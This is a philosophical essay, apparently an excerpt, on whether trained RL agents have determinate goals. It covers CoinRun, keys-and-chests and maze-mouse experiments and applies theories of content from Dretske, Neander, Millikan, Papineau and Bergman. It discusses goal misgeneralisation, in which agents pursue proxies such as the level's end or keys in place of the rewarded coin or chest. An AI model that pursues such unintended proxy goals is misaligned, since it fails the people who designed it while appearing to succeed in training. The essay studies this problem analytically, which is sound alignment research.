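Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (Scientific American, 1981) describes how the field lines slope, so bacteria that swim along them go down towards the mud. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen, which is scarce in the sediment on the ocean floor. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can follow it upwards to their death.

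Dretske thought the bacteria might be a natural example of a mistake. If their magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, a bar magnet that leads them to their death has fooled them. But we can also say that the function is to indicate magnetic north, or just the direction of the local field. If it is the local field, the magnets indicated it correctly, and the bacteria died without any error.

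This problem would remain even if magnetic north and oxygen-free sediment often lay in different directions. The magnets helped the bacteria find sediment by lining them up with the field, so both effects contributed to their survival. A biologist can test whether hearts exist because they pump or because they thump, since thumping doesn't help the animal survive. A similar test can't distinguish between the field and the sediment, because losing either effect would kill the bacteria.

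A second sense wouldn't solve the problem. If the bacteria also avoided light, their inner state could still be about "magnetic north or dim light" rather than the sediment. Yet people's perceptions don't seem to be ambiguous in this way. Someone who walks across a room to sit on a chair must see it as a solid object, not as a pattern of light on her retina.

Karen Neander gave an example with a longer chain of effects. In a population of antelopes, a change in the shape of haemoglobin increases oxygen uptake. The antelopes can then live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, so they are better fed, more resistant to disease and better at escaping predators, and they leave more offspring. All of these effects helped the new haemoglobin to spread, so on the usual account of functions, each of them is one of its functions.

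The same thing happens with desires. A desire for food leads someone to reach for a sandwich, eat it and absorb the nutrients, which in the long run improves her chances of having descendants. Every step helped the ability to form such desires spread. Most people would say that she wants to eat, but if a desire is for whatever effect it has the function of producing, it seems that any of these steps could be what she wants. Papineau has proposed a way to choose one, but whether it works is controversial.

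In CoinRun, a sequence of steps leads from the agent's output to the change in its weights. The agent kept running right because this whole sequence recurred throughout training. The table shows which steps still occur in a typical test run where the agent misses the coin.

| Step in training | Does it happen in the test run? |
|---|---|
| The network outputs the key press for "right" | Yes |
| The character moves right | Yes |
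| The character reaches the wall at the right-hand end | Yes |
| The character touches the coin | No |
| A reward of 10 arrives | No |
| The weights change and make such moves more likely | No, because the researchers have stopped training |

The agent succeeds if its goal is one of the first three steps and fails if it is one of the last three. The wall doesn't quite fit the list, because the character could have touched the coin without touching the wall, though getting to that part of the level was a step on the way.

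The last step, changing the weights, is an absurd goal for the agent to have, but we need a reason to exclude it. Rewarded moves persisted because the weights changed, so a theory that counts every useful effect as a function has to count this one too. The first step, pressing the key for right, is a goal that an agent could hardly fail to reach. An adequate theory would have to exclude both steps and then determine whether the goal is to reach the wall or the coin.

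More evidence wouldn't help us make this choice. With the goals in Fodor's example, we can at least move the coin and see what the agent does. Here we already know what happened at every step, in training and in the test. Unless some principle picks out one step, there is no fact about which one counts.

Some philosophers accept that conclusion for simple creatures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett thinks this indeterminacy is unproblematic. Papineau once thought that creatures without beliefs and desires have no determinate contents, but later gave up this view. Bergman argues that the frog's indeterminacy is mild, more like the vagueness of an ordinary word than a total lack of meaning, and that there are good reasons to think human beliefs and desires don't share it. He adds that this indeterminacy would explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog.

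The comparison with vagueness fits CoinRun fairly well. People who disagree about exactly who counts as bald still agree about most heads. Similarly, every successful training run in CoinRun counts as a success under all the candidate goals. Only unusual runs, such as those in which the agent runs past a moved coin, count as a success under some goals and a failure under others. But these are the runs researchers most want to judge.

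### Keys and Chests

The keys-and-chests experiment shows the difference between steps in a chain more clearly than CoinRun does. Matthew Barnett suggested the idea, and Langosco and colleagues built the game by adapting Heist, a Procgen maze game. They rewarded the agent for opening chests but not for collecting the keys that opened them. Keys were scarce in training and plentiful in the test.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version with 3 keys and 10 chests in nearly all training levels, so each key an agent picks up lets it open one more chest. Their test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so only the first three keys an agent picks up are useful. Agents trained in the ordinary way put too much effort into keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels had many keys and few chests.

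An agent that picked up every key and then stood still would have earned nothing in training, so the reward did distinguish collecting keys from opening chests. But it didn't distinguish an agent that collected keys because they open chests from one that collected keys regardless, as long as the agent also went to chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys made an attractive proxy because they were less sparse than the reward for opening chests.

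In the test, the agent's detour to collect useless keys before opening the last chest needn't have reduced its reward much on its own. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a 50-step delay reduces the value of a chest by about 5%. But when the agent spent the rest of an episode chasing the pictures of its keys, it left chests unopened, and its reward in the test was much lower than in training.

The agent fails at some point whether its goal is to open chests or to collect keys. If its goal is to open chests, it fails when it wastes time on keys it can't use. Collecting keys was a good way to open chests when keys were scarce, but they no longer are. If its goal is to collect keys, it does very well with the useless keys but fails with the pictures, which aren't keys.

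The agent keeps collecting keys after it has enough to open every chest. This could mean that keys have become a goal in their own right, since an agent that collected them only to open chests would stop when it had enough. But the agent could also want to open chests and be unable to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. It never had more keys than it could use during training, so it had no reason to learn that comparison.

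Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". An agent that fits this description is drawn to both keys and chests, but nothing in it has to connect them as means and end. If nothing does, there would be no fact about whether it wants keys for the sake of chests, even though each attraction might be real and measurable.

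They also compare proxies of this kind with human goals. Evolution favours leaving descendants, but humans tend to care more about things like food and love. We don't say that a childless couple who enjoy their dinner have failed to get what they wanted. By that standard, the agent succeeds whenever it picks up a key. But we are sure about the couple partly because they can tell us they wanted dinner, and because they would still want it if they learned it would not lead to children. The agent can't tell us what it wants, and without more training it can't learn that a key is useless.

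### How finely to describe a goal

Thoughts can differ even when they are about the same thing. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that the Morning Star is wet and the Evening Star isn't. *Information and Content* uses this example, which goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege, to explain why a theory of content has to distinguish between equivalent contents. Desires can differ in the same way, since that person might want to visit the Morning Star but not the Evening Star.

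Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a similar problem about AI agents in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They discuss a definition on which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimizing for that outcome. On this definition, a mouse that wanders randomly through a maze is not directed towards the cheese at all, and one that always takes the single best route is maximally directed towards it.

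Rajcic and Søgaard ask what exactly the second mouse wants. It may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or only to secure it for later. It may just want to stop being hungry. We could replace the piece with another one, move it to a different maze, or separate out its proteins and see which part the mouse goes for. We can always add one more condition to the description of a goal and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. Their other example is a tennis player who may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win in less than a certain time.

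The CoinRun agent's training fits "touch the coin", "touch the coin before time runs out", "touch a coin of this colour" and "touch a coin next to a wall" equally well. Moving the coin tests only the last. A designer who placed the coin at random in half the levels would get an agent that goes to coins in many places, but she still wouldn't know how it would respond to coins of a different colour.

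Experiments can answer many of these questions. If the mouse ignores cream cheese, its goal doesn't extend to cream cheese, at least for now. The only difficulties in these cases are that we have to run the test to find out, and that there is always another variation to try. But a test can also produce a response that nothing in the mouse determined beforehand, because a mouse that has never encountered cream cheese may just have to react to it in some way.

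Other distinctions between goals are too fine for any experiment to settle. In CoinRun, touching the coin always ends the level, so under the game's rules "touch the coin" and "touch the coin and so end the level" are satisfied in exactly the same cases. A person could have one thought without the other, and we could find out by talking to her. Nothing comparable exists in the CoinRun agent, so there is probably no fact about which of these goals it has. This doesn't affect whether the agent has failed, because it can't satisfy one description without satisfying the other. Differences between goals matter to that question only if some level could reveal them.

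Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that "goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively". They think measuring it shows how well a system fits the framework we use to model it, rather than a property of the system itself. Some of their arguments support a weaker conclusion.

In one argument, two mice can both smell the cheese and see each other. If they are competing, a mouse that sees its rival move away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's choice then depends on its beliefs about the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goals hard to measure by modelling choices, but Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something is not evidence of its absence.

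They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realize the same goal in so many different ways that the goal can't be recognized from the weights. But each network had learned one particular task, even though the classifier couldn't identify it, and giving the network a few examples to sort would probably have shown which.

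The argument that there is no objective fact about which goal a system has depends on Dennett's view of goals. On that view, several goal-based explanations can be equally valid if each predicts the system's behaviour well in its own context, so "cheese" and "food" are both correct for a mouse that has never had to choose between them. If a goal is instead a state inside the mouse, one of them may be wrong. The cheese examples don't decide between these views.

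Rajcic and Søgaard also give a reason why examining an agent's internals might not be enough to identify its goal. A mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow, so its goal may depend partly on its surroundings. By the same reasoning, the coin in CoinRun could be the agent's goal even if its network can't detect the coin. They still accept measurements of goal-directedness as useful tools, as long as researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

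### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has a similar problem. Langosco and colleagues draw on Amin and Singh's distinction between two reasons why the inference can fail. Sometimes the candidate reward functions are different ways of writing the same preferences. In other cases, they would lead to different behaviour in some situations, but the observer hasn't seen the agent in any of those situations.

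Abel and Ho explain the first case with a standard result from decision theory. If a set of numbers represents someone's preferences, multiplying every number by a positive constant and adding another constant gives a set that represents those preferences equally well. For example, if an agent values getting the coin at 10 and missing it at 0, doubling these values and adding 3 gives 23 and 3. If one route has a 60% chance of reaching the coin and another has a 50% chance, the routes have expected values of 6 and 5 under the first pair of numbers, and 15 and 13 under the second. Both pairs rank the first route higher, and they rank the options in every other choice the same way too. There is therefore no fact about whether the agent values the coin at 10 or at 23.

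The coin and the right-hand end seem to belong to the second case, since the two goals lead to different behaviour in a level where the coin has been moved. Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent has a particular reward function and that the observer only needs to see more of its behaviour to identify it. That assumption is reasonable for the woman who drove to the same office for ten years. She wanted to get to work all along, though a neighbour who followed her every day couldn't have told whether she wanted that or to get to that building.

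The CoinRun agent differs from her because it had no experience outside the training levels, while her goal came from a life that included much more than the drive. The levels therefore limited both what an observer could see and what the agent could learn. When the agent runs past a moved coin, we learn something about the network, but we may not be learning which goal it had been pursuing all along.

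Abel and Ho propose that a reward function means a ranking of policies. On the training levels, any policy reaches the right-hand end exactly as often as it reaches the coin, so a reward for either ranks all policies in the same order. On their proposal, the two rewards then mean the same thing, just as rewards of 10 and 23 do. If we include levels with a moved coin, the rankings differ, and the rewards express different goals. So whether the training reward expressed a goal about coins in particular depends on whether levels the agent never played count towards what the reward meant.

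## Proposed ways to single out one goal

Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing among the contents that a history of selection leaves open, but most address only part of the problem. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* distinguishes two parts. "Horizontal" indeterminacy concerns different points along one causal path, such as a mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on a dragonfly's retina. "Vertical" indeterminacy concerns different properties of a single thing, such as the mosquito's being small, black and nutritious.

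In CoinRun, the steps from the key press to the change in the weights raise the horizontal problem. The yellow line in the maze raises the vertical problem, because a single object was both yellow and a line. The coin and the wall fit neither problem well, because they were separate objects that stood side by side and neither caused the other.

### Learning new signs of the same thing

Fred Dretske conceded that a creature with only one way of detecting something, like the bacteria that steer by magnets, has no clear capacity for error, but he thought that a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing does. Garson illustrates this in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, either of which puts its brain into the same state. The state can't be about the image on the rat's retina, because a rattle also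 produces it, or about the rattle, because the image also produces it. It might still be about "image or rattle". But if the rat can learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell, the list of signs has no fixed end, and what they have in common is the snake.

The CoinRun network learned nothing during the test, so it couldn't pick up new signs then. During training it could, because the learning rule strengthened whatever responses led to reward. When Langosco and colleagues put coins in random places in a few training levels, the resulting agents were much better at going for them. If the learning rule counts as part of the agent, Dretske's condition therefore favours the coin as the goal. Touching coins determined which responses the rule strengthened, and the end wall was only a sign of the coin, like the snake's rattle. On this reading, the agent made a mistake when it followed the sign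 to a place with no coin.

But the original agent never encountered a coin anywhere else. Like the bacteria, it had one set of cues. It could have learned others, but its training never used that capacity. The condition is also controversial because it seems to deny that innate senses can misrepresent anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement. He still held that learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

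Peter Schulte replaces learning with constancy, the ability to keep track of a stable feature while the signals from it vary. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond to a worm-like object one centimetre high whether it is far away and covers 2 degrees of the toad's view or close and covers 32 degrees. The object is present every time, although no single pattern on the retina is. A long list of alternative patterns would also cover every case, so Schulte adds that the content should be the most natural cause, meaning the one least like a list.

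Garson finds this addition ad hoc and prefers Dretske's solution because it relies on the fact that some animals can learn new signs. Schulte has replied that Dretske's solution has difficulty with functions that change. Their dispute matters less for CoinRun than for toads because, although under either proposal the network's states would not be about patterns of pixels, the coin and the wall are both objects in the level, and constancy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

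### Means and ends

Karen Neander's rule does without a learning condition. A toad's visual system responds to patterns of light, and by doing so it responds to worms. It doesn't respond to worms as a way of responding to light. Her rule can be put like this, where R is a perceptual state, C is a distant cause and Q is a nearer one:

R is about C, and not about Q, if

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
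2. where selection also favoured producing R in response to Q, it did so because responding to Q was a means to responding to C, and not the other way round.

In CoinRun, the network responded to pixels as a means of responding to walls, gaps and monsters, so under this rule its states are about those objects rather than the pixels. If the network never responded to the coin, its states are not about the coin. If the rule were extended from perception to goals, it would support the view that the agent succeeded at something other than getting the coin.

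Schulte objects that the rule can pick out something too far removed from what the animal sees. He imagines an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads evolved to snap at the red ones because they need potassium. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, so under the rule the toad's state would be about potassium, although Neander wanted such states to be about the visible surfaces of things.

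Someone who thinks the agent failed might welcome this result and argue that the agent likewise responded to the coin by responding to the wall. But potassium turns the insect red, so it is among the causes of what the toad sees. The coin had no effect on the wall, so it was not further back along the causal path to the network's state, and the second clause doesn't apply to it.

The rule doesn't help when we apply it to an agent's effects either. It says that the goal is the end for which the other steps were means. Pressing the key to move right was a means to reaching the end of the level, which was a means to touching the coin. Touching the coin was a means to reward, and reward was a means to changing the weights. By this rule, the agent's goal is to change its own weights, which nobody believes.

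### The job of each part

Papineau has a rule for choosing one function when a part has several. The heart's functions include pumping blood, circulating oxygen and keeping the animal alive. But if oxygen fails to circulate because the lungs aren't working, the heart has still done its own job. Papineau therefore defines a part's specific function as the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis that treats it as a single part and doesn't break it down further. The heart's specific function is pumping blood, and that of a desire for water is getting water into the body.

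In CoinRun, this excludes the last two steps, because the game's code delivers the reward and the training algorithm changes the weights. It is harder to tell whether the agent's job includes getting the coin. By analogy with the lungs, the running does its job even when the agent reaches the right-hand end and the coin is elsewhere. The running has done everything it did in training, and the coin is missing because the researchers moved it.

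Yet a thirsty monkey that reaches a dried-up stream hasn't got what it wanted, although its desire drove it there as it should. We can blame the monkey's false belief about the stream. If one part of the CoinRun network registered where the coin was and another part drove the character there, the driving part could have the specific function of getting the coin, and the mistake would be in the other part. If the network has no such division, the most immediate effect of the whole process is to press the key for right, so the rule would give the agent a goal it could hardly fail to achieve.

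The specific function depends on how we divide the agent into parts, and nobody has shown how the CoinRun network divides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial whether Papineau's rule fully resolves the indeterminacy even for human desires. Schulte argues in *Naturalizing the content of desire* (2019) that the whole approach of identifying a desire's content with an effect it has the function of producing is deeply problematic, and he proposes an alternative.

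A common objection to this approach is that some desires can't help bring about what would satisfy them. Someone can want sunny weather, but no selection process can have favoured that desire for its effect on the weather. Papineau could answer that such desires get their content from concepts that also appear in more basic desires. This objection doesn't affect the CoinRun agent, because it can get coins.

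### Several properties of one object

Millikan's theory has a rule that deals with causal paths and partly helps to choose among properties. A state's content is whatever we have to mention in the least detailed explanation of how the part that uses the state succeeded in the past. For example, a dragonfly has neurons that respond to small moving targets and steer it towards them. To explain how this steering caught mosquitoes, we have to mention a mosquito in the right place, but not gravity or the light on the dragonfly's retina. In CoinRun, the least detailed explanation of how running earned reward mentions the coin, so by this rule the agent failed at its goal.

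Artiga objects that the shortest explanation for the dragonfly still includes too much, because the mosquito had to be nutritious, small enough to catch and free of poison, and all of these helped dragonflies survive. For the yellow line in the maze, the explanation includes too little. The mouse earned its reward by reaching the object that the game rewarded. The object's colour or shape helped the mouse find it, but the rule leaves out whatever mattered only because it produced the state. The goal would then be something like "the object that the game rewards", and an object that the game had never rewarded would not clearly satisfy it.

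Another option is to include in the goal every property that mattered. Nicholas Agar does this for the frog, whose state he takes to mean "small, dark, moving frog food". On this approach, the mouse would want a yellow diagonal line, so a test with a yellow gem and a red line would offer it nothing it wanted. Artiga complains that such contents are determinate but implausible, because scientists don't describe animals that way. The complaint is weaker for the mouse, since researchers do describe its target as "a yellow line". Even so, it is odd to say that an agent that heads straight for the gem is failing to find a yellow line.

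Manolo Martínez suggests that a state's content is the natural kind that explains why the properties go together. Flies are small, dark and nutritious because of what flies are, so the frog's state is about flies. No natural kind explains why the mouse's target was both yellow and a line. Somebody drew it that way, and the coin was next to the wall for a similar reason.

### Changing one feature at a time

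An experimenter can separate features that training kept together and see which one the agent follows. Neander used a similar test to decide which property a system responds to. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar presents the test as follows. One event causes another in virtue of property D and not property Q if the effect would still have occurred with D but without Q, and would not have occurred with Q but without D. The toad's cells fire for a piece of cardboard that has the right shape and movement, but not for food that lacks them. They therefore respond to a worm's shape and movement, not to its being food.

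In CoinRun, the agent moves right rather than toward the coin, even through a wall it can pass. The objection to concluding that its goal is to move right is that an agent seeking coins would do the same if it had a false belief about where they are or could not see them.

In the maze where the mouse went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese, Langosco and colleagues also separated the cheese from the corner during training. They widened the region where the cheese could appear in steps from size 1 to size 16. Mice trained with a wider region did better when the cheese could be anywhere. The corner no longer always held the cheese, but going there still brought the mouse close to it, so the mouse lost little by doing so, and the habit lasted until the region was quite large.

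In their experiment with the yellow line, the line was in a random place in each training maze, so its position gave no clue. The mouse usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a goal of reaching yellow things. But that choice shows only which object attracts the mouse more. Neander would present a yellow gem alone and then a red line alone, to find out whether each attracts it.

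Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found further problems when they repeated the experiment. The program shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line. They therefore built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, with redrawn objects in pure colours and no dead ends, so that the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

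The researchers trained the first 100 agents in the same way except for the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the selection of training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, but several navigated the mazes well and had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, as if they were now choosing by shape.

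The way computers store colour seems to explain this. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green grid. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line using the green grid would detect a yellow gem or a green line, but not a red line. An agent that relied on the red grid would detect the gem but miss the green line.

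To check this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. An agent's preference between the two lines explained only about 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

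"The mouse wants yellow things" is therefore a poor description of most of these agents. "It goes to whatever is bright in the green grid" is better for some of them, but someone looking at the maze on a screen is unlikely to think of testing for that goal. Experiments can only separate the features that an experimenter thinks to vary. Their results also apply to only one network at a time, because the same training procedure produced agents with different preferences.

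### Looking for the cheese inside the network

Another approach is to look inside the network for a state that tracks one candidate goal and not the others. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. The agent had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. They believed they were the first to pinpoint a representation of a goal inside a trained policy network.

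Mini and colleagues first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The network went on to the cheese in 71.4% of cases. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from that square, predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. Even after they allowed for the number of steps to the cheese, the network was more likely to go to it when it was closer in a straight line. They conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the situation. One could also describe it as having a single tendency that gives some weight to both the cheese and the corner, and the predictions would be the same.

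They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which consists of 128 grids of numbers called channels. In 11 of the channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values recorded in another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mostly through the information they carry about the cheese's location, though other information in them also has an effect.

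Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the mouse to a different part of the maze. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

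This is much better evidence for a state about cheese than any CoinRun test provides for a state about coins. Cheese causes the state, the rest of the network uses it to steer, and it was useful in training because the cheese moved around within its region. The state would satisfy Neander's first clause and plausibly Millikan's rule too.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they look more like a belief about where the cheese is. Editing them is like giving the mouse false information. If the mouse then heads for the wrong square, the natural explanation is that something else in the network makes it go to where it registers cheese. That would be the goal, and the edits don't locate it. They do show that the network has the kind of division Papineau's rule needs, with one part that registers a location and another that acts on it.

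Trinh and colleagues later suspected that their CoinRun agents had no inner state about the coin. So even simple agents playing similar games may differ in whether they have an inner state about their target.

### Tests that come after training

The mouse made all its choices between gems and lines after training had ended. If content depends on the history of selection, as Millikan, Neander and Papineau hold, a gem that the mouse first meets in the test can't have helped determine what its goal was about, because nothing researchers do to a finished network can add to that history.

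Balthazar illustrates the difficulty with an imagined species whose visual system could recognize an object's colour in any light, but evolved where the light never changed. Whenever the species' ancestors saw an object of a given colour, the same pattern of light reached their eyes. Long afterwards, the light starts to vary, and their descendants still recognize the colour. Balthazar argues that this later success doesn't show that their visual state was about the colour rather than the pattern of light, because both were present every time the system did what selection favoured it for. A capacity the ancestors never used can't have contributed to the selection. He considers this a minor complaint against Schulte, who could adjust his theory or accept the result.

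Throughout training in the maze, the mouse's target was both yellow and a line, so its tendency to choose a yellow gem over a red line never affected its reward. The test reveals that tendency for the first time.

Defenders of such tests can reply that they are evidence about what happened in training. The network's weights in the test are the ones it had when training stopped, so if it finds its target through the green grid now, it did so in the last training mazes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can describe functions as selected dispositions, which supports this reply. The disposition to approach what is bright in the green grid was active in training and led to reward, so the learning rule strengthened it. If the network had no disposition to respond to shape, the learning rule could not have strengthened one.

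This is a good reply. The reward never distinguished colour from shape, but the network may have, and what the network responded to is as much a part of its history as the reward is. Two mice with identical rewards can therefore have different histories in the respect that matters to Neander. Researchers can also investigate this history by saving copies of a network at intervals during training and testing each one to see whether the response they find at the end was there all along.

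This proposal works only for responses that the network used in training. Many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seemed to use both the red grid and the green grid. In training, both grids always showed the target in the same place, so both responses led to reward and grew stronger. When a test puts a red line and a green line in the same maze, one response has to prevail, but the result can't reveal which one prevailed in training, because the two never conflicted there. If an agent used both grids, its goal was not tied to one rather than the other.

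The reply also concerns what guides the mouse, which may differ from what the mouse is pursuing. A traveller may look for her suitcase at the airport by its red ribbon and pick up someone else's suitcase with the same ribbon. An experiment could show that she goes by the ribbon. But we know she wanted her own suitcase and made a mistake, because she puts the other one back when she opens it and finds a stranger's clothes. The maze mouse may use yellow as the traveller uses the ribbon, but nothing in its behaviour corresponds to putting the suitcase back, because a missing reward doesn't change what it does once its weights are frozen.

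Later tests can establish that a particular mouse network found its target by colour. They can't establish that its goal was a yellow object rather than a line, because the rewarded object was always both, and no other behaviour of the network would show whether yellow was the target or only a sign of it. Training the mouse on mazes with gems and red lines, and rewarding only the lines, would make the two goals differ in reward, but it would determine the mouse's goal from then on without showing what it had been before.

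The CoinRun case differs because the coin and the wall were separate objects and only the coin earned reward. Tests with moved coins give good evidence that training strengthened a tendency to run right that barely depended on seeing the coin. If a goal has to be something the agent responds to, this evidence favours the right-hand end as the goal. If a goal is what the agent's behaviour was selected for bringing about, the evidence only shows how the agent got coins during training, and the coin could still be the goal.

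Someone who finds none of the rules convincing can accept more than one answer. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, proposes that a state may have several contents at once, and calls the set of them its "indeterminacy profile". A profile still excludes some contents. The mouse's could include both "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line", but not "reach the upper right corner", because this mouse's target was in a different place in each maze. Bergman had earlier compared this indeterminacy to the vagueness of ordinary words like "bald", but now thinks they are probably different phenomena.

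## Whether an agent with no single determinate goal can be misaligned

The claim that the CoinRun agent has a determinate misaligned goal has three parts: the agent has a goal, this goal isn't the one its designers intended, and it is one goal in particular, such as reaching the wall. If there is no fact about which of several goals the agent has, the third part is false, but the second may still be true.

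Suppose a woman boards a northbound train from London with a ticket that lets her get off anywhere, and she hasn't decided between York, Durham and Newcastle. She has no particular destination, but a friend waiting for her in Brighton will be disappointed whichever station she chooses. A wind-up toy that walks off a table isn't going to Brighton either, but it has no destination and never will, so it would be a mistake to say it has the wrong one.

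A goal can also differ from the intended one without working against it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a goal misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with the goals people want AI systems to have. If an agent wanted only to reach the right-hand end of the level, its goal would conflict with its designers' goal only in levels where the coin was somewhere else.

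### When every candidate leaves out the coin

Suppose the only candidates for the agent's goal are moving right, reaching the wall and reaching the right-hand end. If the agent has one of these goals and we don't know which, we can still conclude that its goal isn't the coin, because none of the candidates is. If there is no fact about which goal the agent has, that conclusion is less secure, because the agent has no single goal for it to describe.

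Philosophers have a method called supervaluation for a similar problem with vague words. People can draw the line between bald and not bald in slightly different places without misusing the word. On this theory, a sentence is true if it comes out true wherever we draw the line, false if it comes out false wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (Roberts, 2013) gives the standard example of Mark, who is a borderline case. "Mark is bald" is neither true nor false, but "Mark is bald or he isn't" is still true because it holds wherever we draw the line.

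The candidate goals for the CoinRun agent correspond to the different ways of drawing the line. The table shows whether each claim would be true if the agent had the goal at the top of the column, first for the three candidates above and then with the coin added.

| Claim | Move right | Reach the wall | Reach the end | Verdict on these three | Get the coin | Verdict on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
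| Its goal is not to get the coin | True | True | True | True | False | Neither |
| Its goal is to reach the wall | False | True | False | Neither | False | Neither |
| It achieved its goal when it reached the wall without the coin | True | True | True | True | False | Neither |
| It has exactly one of the goals listed | True | True | True | True | True | True |

With three candidate goals, the agent has an unintended goal and achieved it, although there is no fact about which goal that was. If the coin is added as a fourth candidate, both claims become neither true nor false. It is still true that the agent's goal is not *determinately* the coin. A cautious designer may need to know only that, since she wanted an agent whose goal was the coin on every acceptable reading.

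Whether the coin belongs on the list therefore matters. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, shows how a history of selection can rule out some contents without determining which of the rest is correct. A frog's history leaves several contents open for the state that triggers its tongue, but that state can't be about airgun pellets, because snapping at them never helped the frog's ancestors. In the same way, CoinRun's training rules out staying near the start as the agent's goal, but it can't rule out the coin, because touching coins earned the reward.

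If a theory assigns goals based only on the history of success, the coin remains one of the agent's candidate goals, so it can never be simply true that the agent's goal isn't the coin. To rule out the coin, we need a further requirement, such as Neander's condition that a state must be about something the network responded to.

A common objection to supervaluation concerns claims like the one in the last row of the table, that the agent has exactly one of the listed goals. The theory counts this claim as true, yet there is no listed goal that we can truly say the agent has. Likewise, it counts as true that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the not bald, although this is not true of any particular number. Defenders reply that this means only that each way of drawing the boundary puts it at some exact number. The reply is less satisfying here, because whether the agent has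 one goal was part of the dispute, and the theory makes the answer yes just by considering the goals one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses alternatives to supervaluation, including many-valued logic, which allows more than two truth values, and contextualism.

The comparison with vague words may be wrong, because speakers can agree to use "bald" more strictly, but nobody can settle by agreement what the agent's goal was. If the goal has both the coin and the right-hand end as contents, as Bergman's later proposal allows, then a run that ends at the wall without the coin satisfies the second but not the first. Under supervaluation, it would instead be neither true nor false that the agent had succeeded. On both approaches, the agent's goal isn't the coin if the coin is not among the candidates.

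### Testing one intention at a time

Researchers can also ask whether the agent was pursuing the coin without listing other possible goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* does this with a definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

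The formal version compares the agent's policy, π, with an alternative, π̂. Leaving out some detail, the agent intended outcome O if, for some alternative,

expected value of π ≤ expected value of π̂ with O fixed as π would have made it

Suppose an agent values the coin at 10 and the risk of running right at −1. Running right is then worth 9 and standing still is worth 0. If the agent were guaranteed the coin even when standing still, standing still would be worth 10, so it runs in order to get the coin. Now suppose the agent values reaching the right-hand end at 10 and doesn't care about coins. A guaranteed coin would leave the value of standing still at 0, so the agent doesn't intend to get the coin.

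People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she would not give if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to count together as the reason for an action, as long as no smaller set would be enough. That condition excludes the newsletter the charity also sends her.

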